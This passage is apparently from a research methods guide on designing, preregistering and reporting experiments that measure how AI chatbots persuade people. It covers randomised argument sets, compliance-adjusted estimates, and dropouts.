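The researchers first save every message, then mark which arguments were on the participant's own list. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulation in which a program splits each of the persuader's messages into its smallest separate parts before updating the simulated listener's beliefs. The same step would help with real conversations, because a single message can mix an argument on the participant's list with two that are not. A model can do much of this work, but deciding whether two arguments are the same is harder than counting claims, so people should check a sample.

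The researchers can't tell from the logs alone whether new arguments persuade, because the AI may use more of them on people who resist. They therefore have to split the participants at random into two halves. With one half, the AI may use only four arguments from their list, and with the other, only four that are not on it. Both sets should be the same size, or the AI will run out of arguments sooner with one half.

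Neither half will follow the rule perfectly, and participants may raise a forbidden argument themselves. Say a new argument comes up in 90% of the conversations that allow new arguments and in 20% of those that don't. Attitudes in the first half end up 2.8 points higher. The researchers should report this 2.8 first, because it compares everyone in the groups to which chance assigned them. They can then estimate what using a new argument does:

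2.8 / (0.90 − 0.20) = 4.0 points

The division is valid only if the rule affects attitudes solely by changing whether a new argument comes up. This condition would fail if one of the rules made the chatbot evasive. A participant who asks about job losses and gets a reply about rent may lose patience, much as she might with a chatbot that can't use facts. The instructions should let the chatbot briefly acknowledge a forbidden argument without developing it, and the researchers could have people rate how responsive the replies were.

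Dropping the conversations in which the AI broke the rule can partly undo the random assignment. If the AI breaks the rule mostly with stubborn participants, doing so removes stubborn people from one half of the sample but not the other.

Order also matters, since a new argument may persuade people more in the second message than in the ninth. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes recent work by Nakamura and Imai on estimating the effects of feature sequences and positions. A simpler approach is to randomise the order in which the AI may introduce its four arguments.

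Permitted sets let researchers compare new and known arguments in a real exchange, but, as in the first design, the two sets may differ in strength. To randomise familiarity itself, they would again have to teach some people the arguments a week earlier.

### What to preregister and report

Researchers preregister a study by publicly recording their plan before they collect data. This matters more than usual here because the designs produce so many possible comparisons. Five groups alone give ten pairs. The plan should state:

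- the one comparison that answers the main question, such as the difference between the message's effects on exposed and unexposed people
- the argument bank, and the rule for deciding that a participant knows an argument
- who can take part, and which side the message will argue for with each person
- the sample size, and the standard deviation, correlation and smallest effect behind it
- the regression, including every background variable in it
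- what will happen to the data of people who drop out, skip the early reading or talk with an AI that breaks its rule

Researchers need a rule for which side the AI argues, because many studies have it argue against each participant's starting view. In two experiments with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) did this for everyone except those who began between 40 and 60, whose direction was assigned at random. The paper acknowledges that the overall before-and-after changes are therefore not clean estimates of persuasion, although its comparison between people who had and had not read a warning is sound. Researchers who also want to measure the persuasive effect should use the same rule to assign a direction to each member of the control group. Any drift towards the middle will then affect both groups equally and cancel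 out when they are compared.

Choosing background variables in advance also prevents a researcher from trying combinations until one gives the desired result. Borm and colleagues note that picking the variables after looking at the data can lead to spurious results.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) shows why a plan should be tested on fresh participants. The main estimates in its persuasion experiment came from a confirmatory sample that the researchers had kept separate from their pilot. In that sample, people's views shifted less when the model argued against their own party. The pilot had pointed the other way, so relying on it alone would have led to the opposite conclusion.

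The finished report should then give readers enough to redo the subtraction:

- the average and standard deviation of both ratings in every group, along with the differences
- the number of people assigned to each group, and how many returned and finished
- the full texts or conversation logs, the instructions, the exact model version and the dates
- how many participants listed each argument, and how often the coders agreed
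- the arguments and factual claims that each group actually received
- the main result for everyone assigned, and separately for those who followed the plan

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports the results of its persuasion experiment both for the 1,523 people assigned and for the 1,470 who followed the plan. When the two disagree, the result for everyone assigned is safer to rely on, because the people who followed the plan selected themselves.

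Dropouts need the same care. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment without giving a final rating, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. The researchers replaced each missing rating with the person's first one, which assumes that people who left had not changed their minds. Their main findings held.

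Far more people than that will drop out during a week's gap. If a fifth don't come back, the second design has to start with 4,920 people to finish with 3,936. The researchers can limit the damage by assigning the AI message only after people return, so that dropouts can't bias the comparison between people who got the message and people who didn't. Dropouts can still make the exposed and unexposed halves differ, for example if the early argument annoyed some opponents enough to keep them away.
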